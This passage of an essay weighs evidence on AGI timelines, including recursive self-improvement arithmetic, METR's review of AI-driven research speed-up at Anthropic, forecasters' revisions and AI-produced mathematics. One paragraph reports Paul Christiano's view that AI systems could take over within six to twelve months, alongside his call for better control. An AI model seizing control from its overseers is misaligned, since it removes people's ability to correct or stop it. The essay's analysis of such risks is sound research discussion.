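For now, growing revenue gives AI companies the money for more computing power. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in 2026. Construction is less steady, and Epoch expects no data centre to have much more capacity than xAI's Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, followed by a return to the earlier trend by early 2028. This suggests that the largest site will barely grow for about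 a year. The industry's total computing power could still grow during that time, because companies can build more sites of the same size.

The longer-term limit is less controversial. In the 2025 essay, Todd himself expected growth in money, chips and researchers to hit bottlenecks between about 2028 and 2032, unless AI had by then become good enough to do much of the research. If progress depends on inputs that can't keep growing at this rate, the yearly chance of AGI is highest in the next few years and falls afterwards. A forecaster who accepts the argument and reaches 2032 without AGI should then expect a longer wait than they did before.

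Even a late, moderate slowdown could delay these forecasts by more than a year. Suppose horizons double every four months until the end of 2027 and then once a year. The 50% horizon would reach a working year at the end of 2029, about 16 months later than if the four-month doubling had continued. The 80% horizon would reach it at the end of 2031, more than two and a half years later.

### What the trend would have to do

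Suppose that AGI requires an 80% chance of success on tasks that take a person a working year. This threshold is a guess, but applying it to two starting points shows how much the choice between them matters. The table gives the average doubling time needed to reach the threshold by the end of each year, starting first from METR's benchmark (4 hours in April 2026) and then from Naam's estimate for real work at OpenAI (16 minutes in October 2026).

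| Horizon reaches a working year by the end of | From METR's benchmark | From work at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 3.6 months | 2.0 months |
| 2030 | 6.2 months | 3.9 months |
| 2040 | 20 months | 13 months |

AGI by the end of 2028 would require the benchmark trend to run slightly faster than it has recently, and AI to do almost as well in offices as on METR's tasks. If the forecast starts from the workplace figure instead, time horizons would have to double every two months for more than two years. No measured trend is that fast, so that forecast needs another reason to expect acceleration, usually that AI will speed up AI research.

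AGI by 2030 would require much less rapid progress. The benchmark's doubling time could lengthen from four months to six, and the trend would still reach the required level in time. The workplace horizon would have to double about every four months for four years, which matches the benchmark's recent pace but is much faster than what Naam finds at OpenAI. Someone who thinks that the messiness of real work only delays the trend can reasonably give AGI by 2030 a substantial probability, but that probability should be much lower for someone who thinks that AI's performance on real work improves at its own, slower rate.

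A forecaster who expects AGI only after 2040 has to believe either that the doubling time for horizons will rise above a year and stay there, or that AGI depends on something that horizons don't measure. The first would require a large slowdown, because horizons doubled about every seven months even before 2024. The second fits the data better, because METR's results already show models improving quickly at programming while failing to design a single evaluation that its staff would use.

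## The argument from AI that does AI research

Forecasters who expect AGI in two or three years usually expect progress to speed up on the way, because AI will do more and more of the research that improves AI. The argument describes a loop:

1. AI speeds up AI researchers' coding and experiments.
2. The researchers find better methods sooner.
3. Better methods produce better AI.
4. The better AI speeds up the next round by more than the last one.

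People in the field call this recursive self-improvement, or RSI. They mostly agree about the first three steps. A short timeline usually depends on the fourth step, because the loop would not bring AGI much closer if each round took longer than the last.

### When the loop speeds up

Software efficiency is the capability a company gets from a fixed amount of computing power. Suppose AI does all the research at a company whose stock of chips never grows. Each time the company doubles its software efficiency, the same chips can do twice as much research. But researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first, so each doubling needs more research than the last. Progress speeds up only if research capacity grows faster than the amount of research each doubling needs.

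The outcome depends on a number r, which is how many times software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Each doubling of efficiency needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the previous one, but after each doubling the company can do research twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 times as long as the one before, which is less time if r is above 1 and more if r is below 1. The table shows one case of each, assuming the first doubling takes a year.

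| Doubling of software efficiency | r = 2 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 8.5 months | 24 months |
| Third | 6 months | 48 months |
| Fourth | 4.2 months | 96 months |
| Fifth | 3 months | 192 months |
| All five | Under 3 years | 31 years |

If r is 2, the formula predicts infinitely many doublings within 41 months, so something outside the formula would have to stop them. One limit is that a company has to train a new model before it can benefit from a better training method. Lifland and colleagues added this delay to the AI Futures Project's model in August 2026, which lowered the model's estimated chance of very fast acceleration.

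In 2026 people still do much of the research, so doubling software efficiency less than doubles the amount of research a company can do, which makes the condition harder to meet. If r is 2, each doubling of efficiency has to raise the speed of research by more than 41% for the next doubling to come sooner. A company could therefore fail to meet the condition today but meet it once AI does nearly all the research.

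A company can also speed up for a time without crossing the threshold, because its supply of chips is growing. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that the number of AI systems companies can run at a given level of ability grows about 25-fold a year, with a factor of ten coming from lower running costs and 2.5 from more chips. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. If AI comes to do as much research as people do and its numbers keep growing at anything like that rate, total research effort will jump, whatever r is. The threshold determines whether the acceleration could continue after growth in chips slows.

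### How the AI Futures Project gets a date

The AI Futures Project built a model of this loop to make a forecast. The model tracks effective compute, which is the computing power used in training multiplied by software efficiency. In the model, an automated coder arrives when effective compute reaches a level that the forecasters have to choose.

They now have three ways of setting it. The original one used METR's time horizons, so they had to guess how long a horizon an automated coder needs. In August, Lifland and colleagues added AI company revenue and coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes software engineers at the leading companies. They prefer uplift because they are much less uncertain about what value corresponds to an automated coder. All three methods gave similar dates, which encouraged the forecasters, although the same people chose the inputs for each method.

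A simplified version of the uplift method needs only three numbers. Kokotajlo's median estimates in August were a current uplift of 2, a threshold of 20 for an automated coder, and a doubling time of five months for "uplift minus one". He subtracts one because an uplift of 1 means AI adds no speed. When uplift rises from 1.25 to 1.5, engineers become only 20% faster, but the speed AI adds doubles.

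Uplift minus one has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19) ≈ 4.25 doublings. At five months each, that is about 21 months, so the automated coder arrives in May 2028. The next table changes only the doubling time.

| Doubling time of uplift minus one | Wait from mid-August 2026 | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 months | 15 months | November 2027 |
| 4 months | 17 months | January 2028 |
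| 5 months | 21 months | May 2028 |
| 7 months | 30 months | February 2029 |
| 9 months | 38 months | October 2029 |

Each extra month of doubling time delays the automated coder by more than four months, but the data for choosing it are poor. In surveys of Anthropic's employees, coding uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so uplift minus one grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened this to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview, the latest model in the data, was above Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo then chose five months, partly in deference to colleagues whose "subjective sense" was that growth was slower.

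The starting value matters about as much. Kokotajlo's lower bound comes from an experiment in which METR (2026) timed software developers with and without AI. The results implied an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, but METR considers this estimate too low because developers who disliked working without AI increasingly refused to take part. METR also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who volunteered, and its measurements of working time were unreliable for people who ran several AI agents at once. With the same five-month doubling time, starting from 1.2 instead of 2 would move the forecast for the automated coder to May 2029. Starting from 4, the average in Anthropic's April survey, would move it to September 2027.

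The model assumes that companies go as fast as technically feasible. Even then, an automated coder does only part of AI research, since researchers also have to choose which experiments are worth running. People in the field call this skill research taste, and many of them consider it the main thing AI research still needs people for.

### What the companies report

Anthropic keeps an index of how much of its research Claude does. Claude "led" under 1% of the measured tasks in February 2026 and 26% in August, according to *2027*, a personal newsletter post by therandomarchivist that collects such figures. People still supervised the work Claude led, and Anthropic used its own models to rate the tasks. In August, about 30,000 research and engineering agents were running at once on the company's main internal platform.

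Claude's share of tasks can differ from its share of progress. If Claude had completed that 26% of tasks instantly and the remaining work had taken as long as before, research would have gone about 1.35 times as fast. Any larger speed-up would have to come from Claude's help on the tasks that people still led. Todd extrapolated from Anthropic's data that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly come near full automation by the end of that year. The extrapolation would fail if the tasks left to people were much harder to hand over.

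According to therandomarchivist's account of the system card that OpenAI released on 17 November, GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model the company has deployed to outside users with a "High" rating for self-improvement under its safety rules. In one test, Astra rewrote the training process for a small language model and cut its training time by an average of 43%, making training about 1.75 times as fast. The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol cut it by 15% and did not get the rating. The test used short experiments with a clear numerical target and did not require the model to choose a research question.

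An October benchmark called RSI Arena gave ten AI agents an untuned language model and a budget for experiments. All ten turned it into a working assistant. The best agent, which ran on GPT-6 Astra, closed a median 76% of the gap to a reference model that had been trained as an assistant. The agents reproduced a process that people had developed, so the result is better evidence of engineering skill than of an ability to find new methods.

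Anthropic has also reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that this implies an uplift of more than 2 for researchers, even though coding is only part of their job. The uplift depends on how much code contributes to research output. If output depended one-third on code and two-thirds on other work, combined as economists usually model such inputs, eight times as much code would double it (8^(1/3) = 2). But Kwa assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

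Employees' estimates are much higher. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal Slack polls, users of Anthropic's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. That was double what they had said a few months earlier about Claude Mythos 5. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR called the polls very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and speeding up employees does not speed up the whole company as much. In May, METR (2026) had similarly criticized a survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report, partly for its small sample and the way it framed the questions.

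### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The strongest evidence for the loop is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and data on training compute, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about 15 people. Anthropic did not pay METR, but gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. Anthropic withheld a few items as too sensitive and excluded some topics from the interviews.

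METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The published calculation uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was less certain overall and would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3.

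METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. If the 80% guess is right, AI was making progress about 1.7 times as fast. Staff told METR that AI mainly assisted researchers and did little fully autonomous research, though there were signs that this would soon change.

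Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 estimated the acceleration at 1.7. Data from three unreleased models, whose training finished between July and October, raise the estimate to 1.9. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi accepts that someone looking only at public models could see one jump, at Mythos Preview, and otherwise no change of pace. The unreleased models make that reading much harder to defend, but outsiders cannot test them.

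The estimate also varies from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' ability, in which case some of the acceleration is only catching up, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. The best public score on Epoch's own index rose by about 16 points a year between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, compared with a trend of 14, so progress at the public frontier came nowhere near doubling in speed.

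Toby Ord also estimates that progress is only 1.4 times as fast as before, but he uses a different argument, which 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* calls the strongest criticism it has seen. Mythos came from a much larger training run, and such runs usually bring a one-time gain in ability, so Ord adjusts for that gain. If AI still accounted for 80% of the remaining acceleration, its contribution alone would make progress about 1.3 times as fast, a much weaker feedback loop than the headline suggests.

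Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview fits part of this criticism. In a passage quoted in Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, the company said that the gains it could identify were "confidently attributable to human research, not AI assistance". This also fits METR's view that AI was not the main cause at first. The case for a loop therefore depends mostly on what happened after Mythos Preview, including models the public has not seen.

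The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris answers Ord by pointing out that METR based its conclusion mainly on evidence other than benchmark scores, which were the part that Anthropic allowed it to publish. METR's full report was about 100 pages long, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR admits that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than would be ideal. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints in full. He said that explaining what drives the speed-up could give other companies a roadmap.

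A reader can reasonably give METR's judgement some weight, since METR saw the data and its team had not expected a large acceleration. The economist Karthik Tadepalli also tried to cast doubt on the result using public data but ended up convinced. But outsiders cannot check the 80% attribution, which supports the loop more directly than the overall acceleration does. The benchmarks consist mainly of tasks that are easy to grade. METR acknowledges that this could exaggerate the improvement, as could an unusually low growth rate at Anthropic before October 2025. METR also says the estimate could be too low, partly because some growth rates have risen further in recent months and the index has sometimes risen less than real achievements would suggest.

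### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic has promised stronger security and monitoring once AI speeds up the company's research enough to produce two years of progress in one. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a private version of the report was less definite and gave a central estimate just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the overall figure exceeded two.

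METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of the main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, which no measurement of this kind can distinguish from 2. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

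Anthropic has since changed its position. According to 80,000 Hours, the company says in its latest filing for its stock-market listing that it has crossed the threshold, based on its current pace and what it expects from its next models. Investors may find rapid progress attractive, so the filing is not a neutral source. But the admission commits Anthropic to costly precautions and contradicts the impression it gave in August.

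### Why forecasters revised their views in November

The AI Futures Project had expected benchmark trends to slow down, if anything, but they sped up by an amount Kokotajlo had thought about 4% likely. The forecasters also found that, if METR is right, AI is speeding up research about five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Lifland had expected a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) around 2030, but he moved his median to 2027 after the report. One of the team's extrapolations, which assumes that the recent pace continues, gives a 65% chance of an SAR by the end of 2027.

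Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, responded with three days of talks. According to Zvi's summary, Christiano thinks AI is on course for very rapid progress very soon, and that AI systems could take over within six to twelve months. Christiano wants companies to pause until their security and their control over AI are much better. Zvi lists the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Christiano about this, among those who revised their timelines after the report.

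Ryan Greenblatt, who studies risks from AI, had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. He now says he was seriously wrong and that METR's report makes superintelligence within one to two years seem considerably more likely to him. Jack Clark, another Anthropic co-founder, had changed his forecast before the report came out. On 12 October he moved his preferred year for full recursive self-improvement from 2028 to 2027, after new results on AI's scientific creativity and research judgement.

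Most of these revisions rely on METR's report, so they don't independently confirm each other. Lifland's team calls the report the biggest single source of its change. The report can justify a large increase by a forecaster who had given a SAR in 2027 a low probability. To go from 15% to 55%, for example, a forecaster needs evidence about seven times as likely if a SAR arrives in 2027 as if it does not. An unexpected doubling of the pace could be evidence that strong if it is real and AI caused it. The ratio should be smaller for a forecaster who thinks Ord may be right, because a one-time gain from a larger training run could easily happen years before a SAR.

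Zvi agrees that timelines should have become shorter, but he worries that some people now treat full superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline when it is only a possibility. Past observations are noisy, and in an exponential forecast a small change in the rate of acceleration can change the date a lot. The uplift calculation is similarly sensitive. Shortening the doubling time from five months to four moves the forecast date for the automated coder from May 2028 to January 2028.

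He also thinks forecasters should have revised their forecasts before METR's report. Anthropic and OpenAI had already described a similar pace, and six weeks earlier the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5. On this view, the large revisions in November were mostly late responses to earlier evidence. This is partly right, but a company's claims about its own speed deserve less trust than the same conclusion from outsiders who have seen its data, so it was reasonable to wait for METR's report before making part of the revision.

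### Scarce computing power for experiments

A common objection is that research needs experiments as well as ideas, and experiments need chips. A million AI systems doing research would still have to share their company's computing power, and many of them would be waiting for results. Ege Erdil, an AI researcher who expects a much slower and broader transformation of the economy, is one of the objection's main defenders.

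To include the objection in the loop, suppose that research output depends equally on labour and on computing power for experiments. Doubling the number of AI researchers on the same chips then raises output by only 41%. If r is 2, the second doubling of efficiency would take twelve months, as long as the first, and so would every later one. If r is 1.5, each doubling would take 12% longer than the one before. Scarce computing power can therefore stop the acceleration even when r is well above 1.

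The growth rates in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* support the same conclusion. If the number of AI researchers grows 25-fold in a year while the chips available to run them grow only 2.5-fold, and the chips available for experiments also grow 2.5-fold, each researcher will have a tenth as many chips for experiments at the end of the year as at the start.

Supporters of *AI 2027* reply that better researchers use computing power more efficiently. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* says about half the growth in AI since 2020 has come from better algorithms. If algorithms improved ten times as fast while computing power stayed constant, AI as a whole would still improve five times as fast. The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that algorithms could improve ten times as fast without more chips for experiments, and Erdil argues they could not.

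A better reply is that AI may learn to choose experiments well and so need fewer of them. TasteVal, a benchmark of research judgement, gives mixed evidence. On a measure based on computing power for experiments, AI's performance recently doubled about every three months. On a stricter measure, the quality of the final result for a fixed budget, it doubled only every 14.6 months, according to therandomarchivist. The second figure matters more to someone with a fixed supply of chips.

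METR looked for this bottleneck at Anthropic and found no sign that computing power for experiments or training would prevent further progress in the next twelve months. It reached the same view about algorithms and data. This is the best available evidence against Erdil's objection, at least for 2027. METR is not confident in this finding, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information. Anthropic redacted the analysis, so nobody else can tell whether those changes were large.

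The staff polls also fit Erdil's objection better than the staff's enthusiasm suggests. If researchers really are 12 times as productive but the company is improving its models only twice as fast, something other than their labour is holding progress back. Delay could explain part of the gap, because the model in the October poll was new and its effects would show up in later models. If the staff's answers are badly exaggerated, as METR suspects they could be, the polls are evidence of neither a bottleneck nor a powerful feedback loop.

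### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Ramez Naam doubts that the loop is strong, because he found a gap between AI's results on benchmarks and on real work inside AI companies, which includes AI research. If AI is improving at that research as slowly as his OpenAI figures suggest, better benchmark scores will not speed up research by much.

But AI can be useful to a researcher without being reliable. One Anthropic researcher told METR, in a remark quoted by 80,000 Hours, that colleagues had found promising directions because they can "spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". An agent that fails nine times in ten has a very short 80% horizon, but it may still save weeks if a person can quickly recognise the one good result. Low success rates are a more serious problem for full automation, where no person chooses among the results.

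Naam also cites work that attributes much of Anthropic's acceleration to faster growth in spending and other inputs. METR's evidence counts against training compute as the cause, and 80,000 Hours reports that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted. Spending on AI agents is harder to separate from the effect of AI doing AI research, because a company that runs more agents is buying more AI labour. The acceleration from that spending would continue only as long as the company could keep paying for more agents or make each one better.

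In July, METR published a note in which the economists Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discussed a new model of whether feedback from AI research could sustain an acceleration by itself. A rough calculation suggests how far Anthropic was from a self-sustaining acceleration. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* puts the yearly improvement in training algorithms at threefold, or ninefold with later refinements to the trained model. If Anthropic doubled that pace, its software efficiency doubled three to six times in the year to October 2026. If AI also went from adding almost nothing to making research 1.8 times as fast over that year, which is 80% of the increase needed to double the pace, then each doubling of efficiency raised research speed by an average of 10% to 20%.

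This is well below the 41% that the loop needs to sustain itself when r is 2. At 20% per doubling, r would have to be nearly 4. So even if METR's estimate is right, the acceleration in 2026 probably depended on growing supplies of chips, money and staff. The latest doublings presumably added more than the average, because Claude was leading far more of the work by August than in February. If AI takes over most of the remaining work in 2027, each doubling could speed up research by much more than 20%, unless experiments run short of computing power first.

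## The argument that essential ideas are missing

In his 2025 dialogue with Abram Demski, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen argues that the large AI companies are probably researching the wrong thing. He thinks AGI needs several ideas that nobody has had yet, and that working three times as fast on something else won't produce them. If he is right, AI could speed up these companies' research without bringing AGI any closer.

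### Why Benson-Tilsen expects a long wait

His argument has four steps:

1. General intelligence probably requires several algorithmic ideas, meaning ideas about how a system can learn and think.
2. A computer does not contain these ideas by default, just as a pile of steel does not happen to be a bridge.
3. There is no strong evidence that people have found all or most of them.
4. Forecasters should therefore be fairly uncertain about when AGI will arrive, and spread their probability over a long period.

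Evolution found the essential ideas, but it searched for a very long time, varied many features of its designs at once, and tested each design by how good a mind grew from it. People have found only a few, and Benson-Tilsen doesn't think those are very impressive. He considers the performance of current systems weak evidence that people have found the rest. The systems do badly on truly novel tasks and need far more data than people do. A person with all the information in a language model could do many things the model can't.

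He distinguishes between originating an idea and copying it. A child mostly works out for herself what a chair is and then learns the word for it, whereas a language model gets the concept from text by people who already had it. A student who rediscovers an old theorem on her own has also originated it, even though it isn't new to the world. Written text also leaves out most of how ideas are discovered. Mathematicians rarely publish their false starts, so a model trained on their finished proofs gets little information about how they reached them.

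The distinction explains how a system could pass almost any exam and still be poor at research. It is hard to apply, though, because nobody can easily tell whether a model copied an idea, combined several old ones or came up with a new one. The point about false starts is also weaker for reasoning models, because they make their own false starts during reinforcement learning, which rewards the attempts that succeed. But this works well only where a program can check the answers.

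People with short timelines see AI doing more and more tasks and conclude that it will soon do truly novel ones too. Benson-Tilsen's main challenge to them is to justify this inference, which they often leave unstated. They might mean that models are becoming more creative and will continue to, that models can help people invent creative AI without being creative themselves, or that models are already fully creative. Each claim needs different evidence, so he is right to ask which one a forecaster is making.

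Benson-Tilsen also needs to defend his own forecast, which gives less than a 4% chance that the work of OpenAI and similar companies leads to AGI by 2030. In mid-2025, Laplace's rule gave 6% to 7% for the same period, and Davidson's more optimistic comparison with other scientific goals gave about 4%. Benson-Tilsen says the evidence points somewhat towards shorter timelines, but his figure is no higher than a base rate that ignores all recent progress. His figure covers only one route to AGI, but that route receives most of the money.

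### Demski's replies

Demski accepts that current models have these weaknesses but doubts that the weaknesses are fundamental. He points out that companies have changed their training methods twice in four years when the old ones were reaching their limits. A model that only imitates human text can't do much better than the people who wrote it. For ChatGPT, released in November 2022, OpenAI also trained the model on people's judgements of its answers, which raised the limit to what people can recognise as good. The reasoning models of September 2024 then learned from problems with checkable answers, so they depended less on human judgement.

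How far this supports a short timeline depends on how many more such changes AGI needs, and neither man gives a number. If they arrive at random, at the same average rate of two every four years, the chance of at least two more between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030 is 59%, and the chance of at least five is 5%. Benson-Tilsen probably wouldn't count Demski's two examples, because he means the kind of idea that most people never have and a great genius has a few times in a lifetime.

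A participant in an earlier live debate compared the search for AGI to whack-a-mole. Each time Demski proposes a way round one weakness, another may appear, so someone who expects AGI soon would need a theory of intelligence that covers all of them. Demski replies that capabilities researchers can fail and try again, unlike those trying to keep a superintelligent AI safe, who may get only one attempt. This is a good answer to the demand for a complete theory, but the ability to retry makes success likely eventually, not necessarily by 2030. Fixing ten weaknesses one after another, at six months each, would take five years.

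Demski's most specific evidence is about one weakness, data efficiency. The BabyLM Challenge is a competition to train language models on about as much language as a child encounters. According to Demski, entrants have matched GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, by adjusting the design and repeating the same text more often. Benson-Tilsen answers that this performance is still much worse than a person's. Both are right. GPT-2 learned from many times as much text, so the results show that researchers can greatly reduce the need for data. But a child who has heard about as much language as the entrants used can do far more than GPT-2, and matching a weak model doesn't show that the same adjustments would close the rest of the gap.

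Demski's strongest reply is that AI does not have to be very creative to bring AGI closer. If it takes over the laborious parts of research, people will have more time to think and will find the next method sooner. Benson-Tilsen agrees that AI can speed up the search for the missing ideas, but thinks it is unlikely to make the search more than about twice as fast. Doubling the earlier rate would still raise the chance of five more changes of method by the end of 2030 from 5% to 37%. But if each missing idea normally takes a generation, doubling the speed makes little difference before 2030.

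METR's finding that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before does not settle this exchange, because METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, and Benson-Tilsen had said in 2025 that he was claiming almost nothing about how fast companies could do what they were already doing. Demski said he did not think his points should convince anyone. His points give good reasons to reject 4%, but they don't justify the 50% or 60% that Benson-Tilsen attributes to him.

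### What other researchers think is missing

Other critics of current methods name more specific gaps.

| Researcher | What is missing | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | A model of the physical world, learned from video and other sensory data, that a system can use to plan | Restated in September 2026 that large language models are not a viable path |
| Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning | Goals, and learning throughout life from the results of one's own actions | Interview, September 2025 |
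| François Chollet, creator of the original ARC-AGI test | The ability to learn new skills efficiently from little experience | In 2025 he shortened his forecast for AGI from about ten years to about five |
| Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI | Continual learning, better use of computers and better handling of images and sound | Interview, October 2025: AGI about ten years away |
| Yarrow Bouchard | Learning from as little data as a person needs | 2025: far below 0.1% by 2032 |

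LeCun still held his view in late 2026. The other statements date from 2025, before GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 and the autumn's results in mathematics, so they don't show what these four think now.

The five draw different conclusions. LeCun and Sutton think that language models are the wrong foundation and that more work on them would not lead to AGI. Karpathy described the gaps he saw as difficult but solvable, so he expected a decade of work. Chollet thought something important was missing and still expected AGI in about five years. A missing idea lengthens a forecast only by the time it takes to find the idea and make it work.

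The evidence for a missing idea is strongest for continual learning. The numbers inside a language model normally stay fixed after training, so whatever it learns on a job survives only in its context (the text it can currently process) or in notes that other software keeps for it. A new employee who forgot everything each evening could get quite far with good notes, and companies are trying a similar approach with models. But the context management that helped Astra so much on ARC-AGI-3's short games may help much less on a job that lasts a year, and Epoch's board-game results are not encouraging either. Nobody yet knows whether better notes will be enough or models will need a new way to learn.

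People often cite a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), whose panel on the future of AI research asked 475 respondents, mostly academics, how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to succeed in producing AGI. Of these, 76% answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely". The question gave no date and did not cover other approaches, so someone who expected a new training method in 2027 and AGI in 2029 would have been among the 76%. Respondents also had to decide what counted as scaling, and some may have considered reasoning models a new approach. The result is good evidence that most of these researchers thought something was missing, but it barely helps in estimating how long it would take to find.

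### Evolution as a limit on the difficulty

Evolution can also support the opposite argument. It produced human intelligence without understanding anything, so repeating its search with enough computing power might produce AGI even if nobody had another good idea.

Ajeya Cotra included this possibility in her 2020 "biological anchors" report. Animals with nervous systems have existed for about 10¹⁶ seconds. She estimated that their nervous systems together did the equivalent of about 10²⁵ computer operations a second, which gives a total of about 10⁴¹ operations. Cotra gave this estimate only 10% of the weight in her forecast, because most of her other methods implied AGI would need far less computing power.

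The evolution estimate does not support a short timeline. If the largest training run of 2026 used 10²⁷ operations, repeating evolution's search would take 100 trillion times as many. If training runs kept growing fourfold each year, companies would reach that level in about 23 years, but few people expect such growth to last that long. The estimate also leaves out the computation needed to simulate the animals' world. Nor does the evolution of intelligence on Earth show how likely it was, since anyone who asks the question must live on a planet where intelligence evolved. Researchers do have one large advantage over evolution, because they can choose what to search for.

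Yudkowsky rejects the whole method in the 2021 dialogue on biology-inspired timelines. He notes that a human brain runs on about 20 watts, and that nobody would forecast AGI for the year when engineers could supply 20 watts to a computer. We can infer little from the resources evolution used about what a different process would use. This is a strong objection to treating 10⁴¹ as a likely requirement, but a weaker objection to treating it as a rough upper limit. Yudkowsky agrees with Benson-Tilsen that AGI depends on knowing how to build it, but he doesn't infer that the knowledge is far off.

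In his 2026 review, Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, attributed the report's late date mainly to Cotra's assumption that algorithms would improve much more slowly than they have. People found better methods faster than a careful forecaster had expected, which counts somewhat against Benson-Tilsen. But many of those improvements made existing methods more efficient, and Benson-Tilsen could reply that AGI needs ideas of another kind.

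### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Mathematics is a better test than most fields of whether AI can produce new ideas, because an argument that settles an open problem cannot have been copied whole. In 2025, Demski complained that when he asked models to prove a new theorem, they usually assumed what they were supposed to prove, and that newer versions only made the error harder to spot. Mathematicians can now catch such errors with Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

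On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, written largely by a model it had not released. It withdrew three of them within 24 hours, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated the central argument of one and a construction used in the other two. OpenAI also corrected or clarified 14 more manuscripts.

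About 42% of the main results have a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable but thinks some contain errors, possibly serious ones. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 of the number theory manuscripts and found seven relevant. The number of confirmed results is therefore well below 722, but it is still remarkable given that each result took the model the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro reasoning.

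OpenAI has not published the problems its model failed to solve, though it says there are thousands. If there were 3,000, the model solved about 11% of the problems it tried. Sutherland wants the company to publish the unsolved problems. If most of them seemed to need a new concept, Benson-Tilsen's argument would look stronger.

People's contribution to OpenAI's mathematical results is hard to establish. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* explains that, for the ten results released in August, the model found the arguments, people used the same model to write them up, and the model then formalised them in Lean. The October papers name no human authors. Several mathematicians suspect that the model chose some of the questions itself, because they were so specialised or went against what experts believed. OpenAI did not reply when Scientific American asked.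 If the mathematicians are right, the model did a part of research that many people still consider human work.

The most important October result was a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which encodes how prime numbers are distributed. It states that, apart from the negative even integers, the function equals zero only at complex numbers with real part ½. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis says only that these real parts are all below some fixed number less than 1. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), number theorists who have gone through the proof had long expected it to need new concepts. They found that it instead connects old ones in unexpected ways, and that it uses techniques two of them had helped to develop.

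### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had found a proof of the full hypothesis with Claude. Five weeks earlier, the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested that progress might come around 2050. Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean code and a four-page note instead of a conventional paper. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, the note's outline does not make sense to experts.

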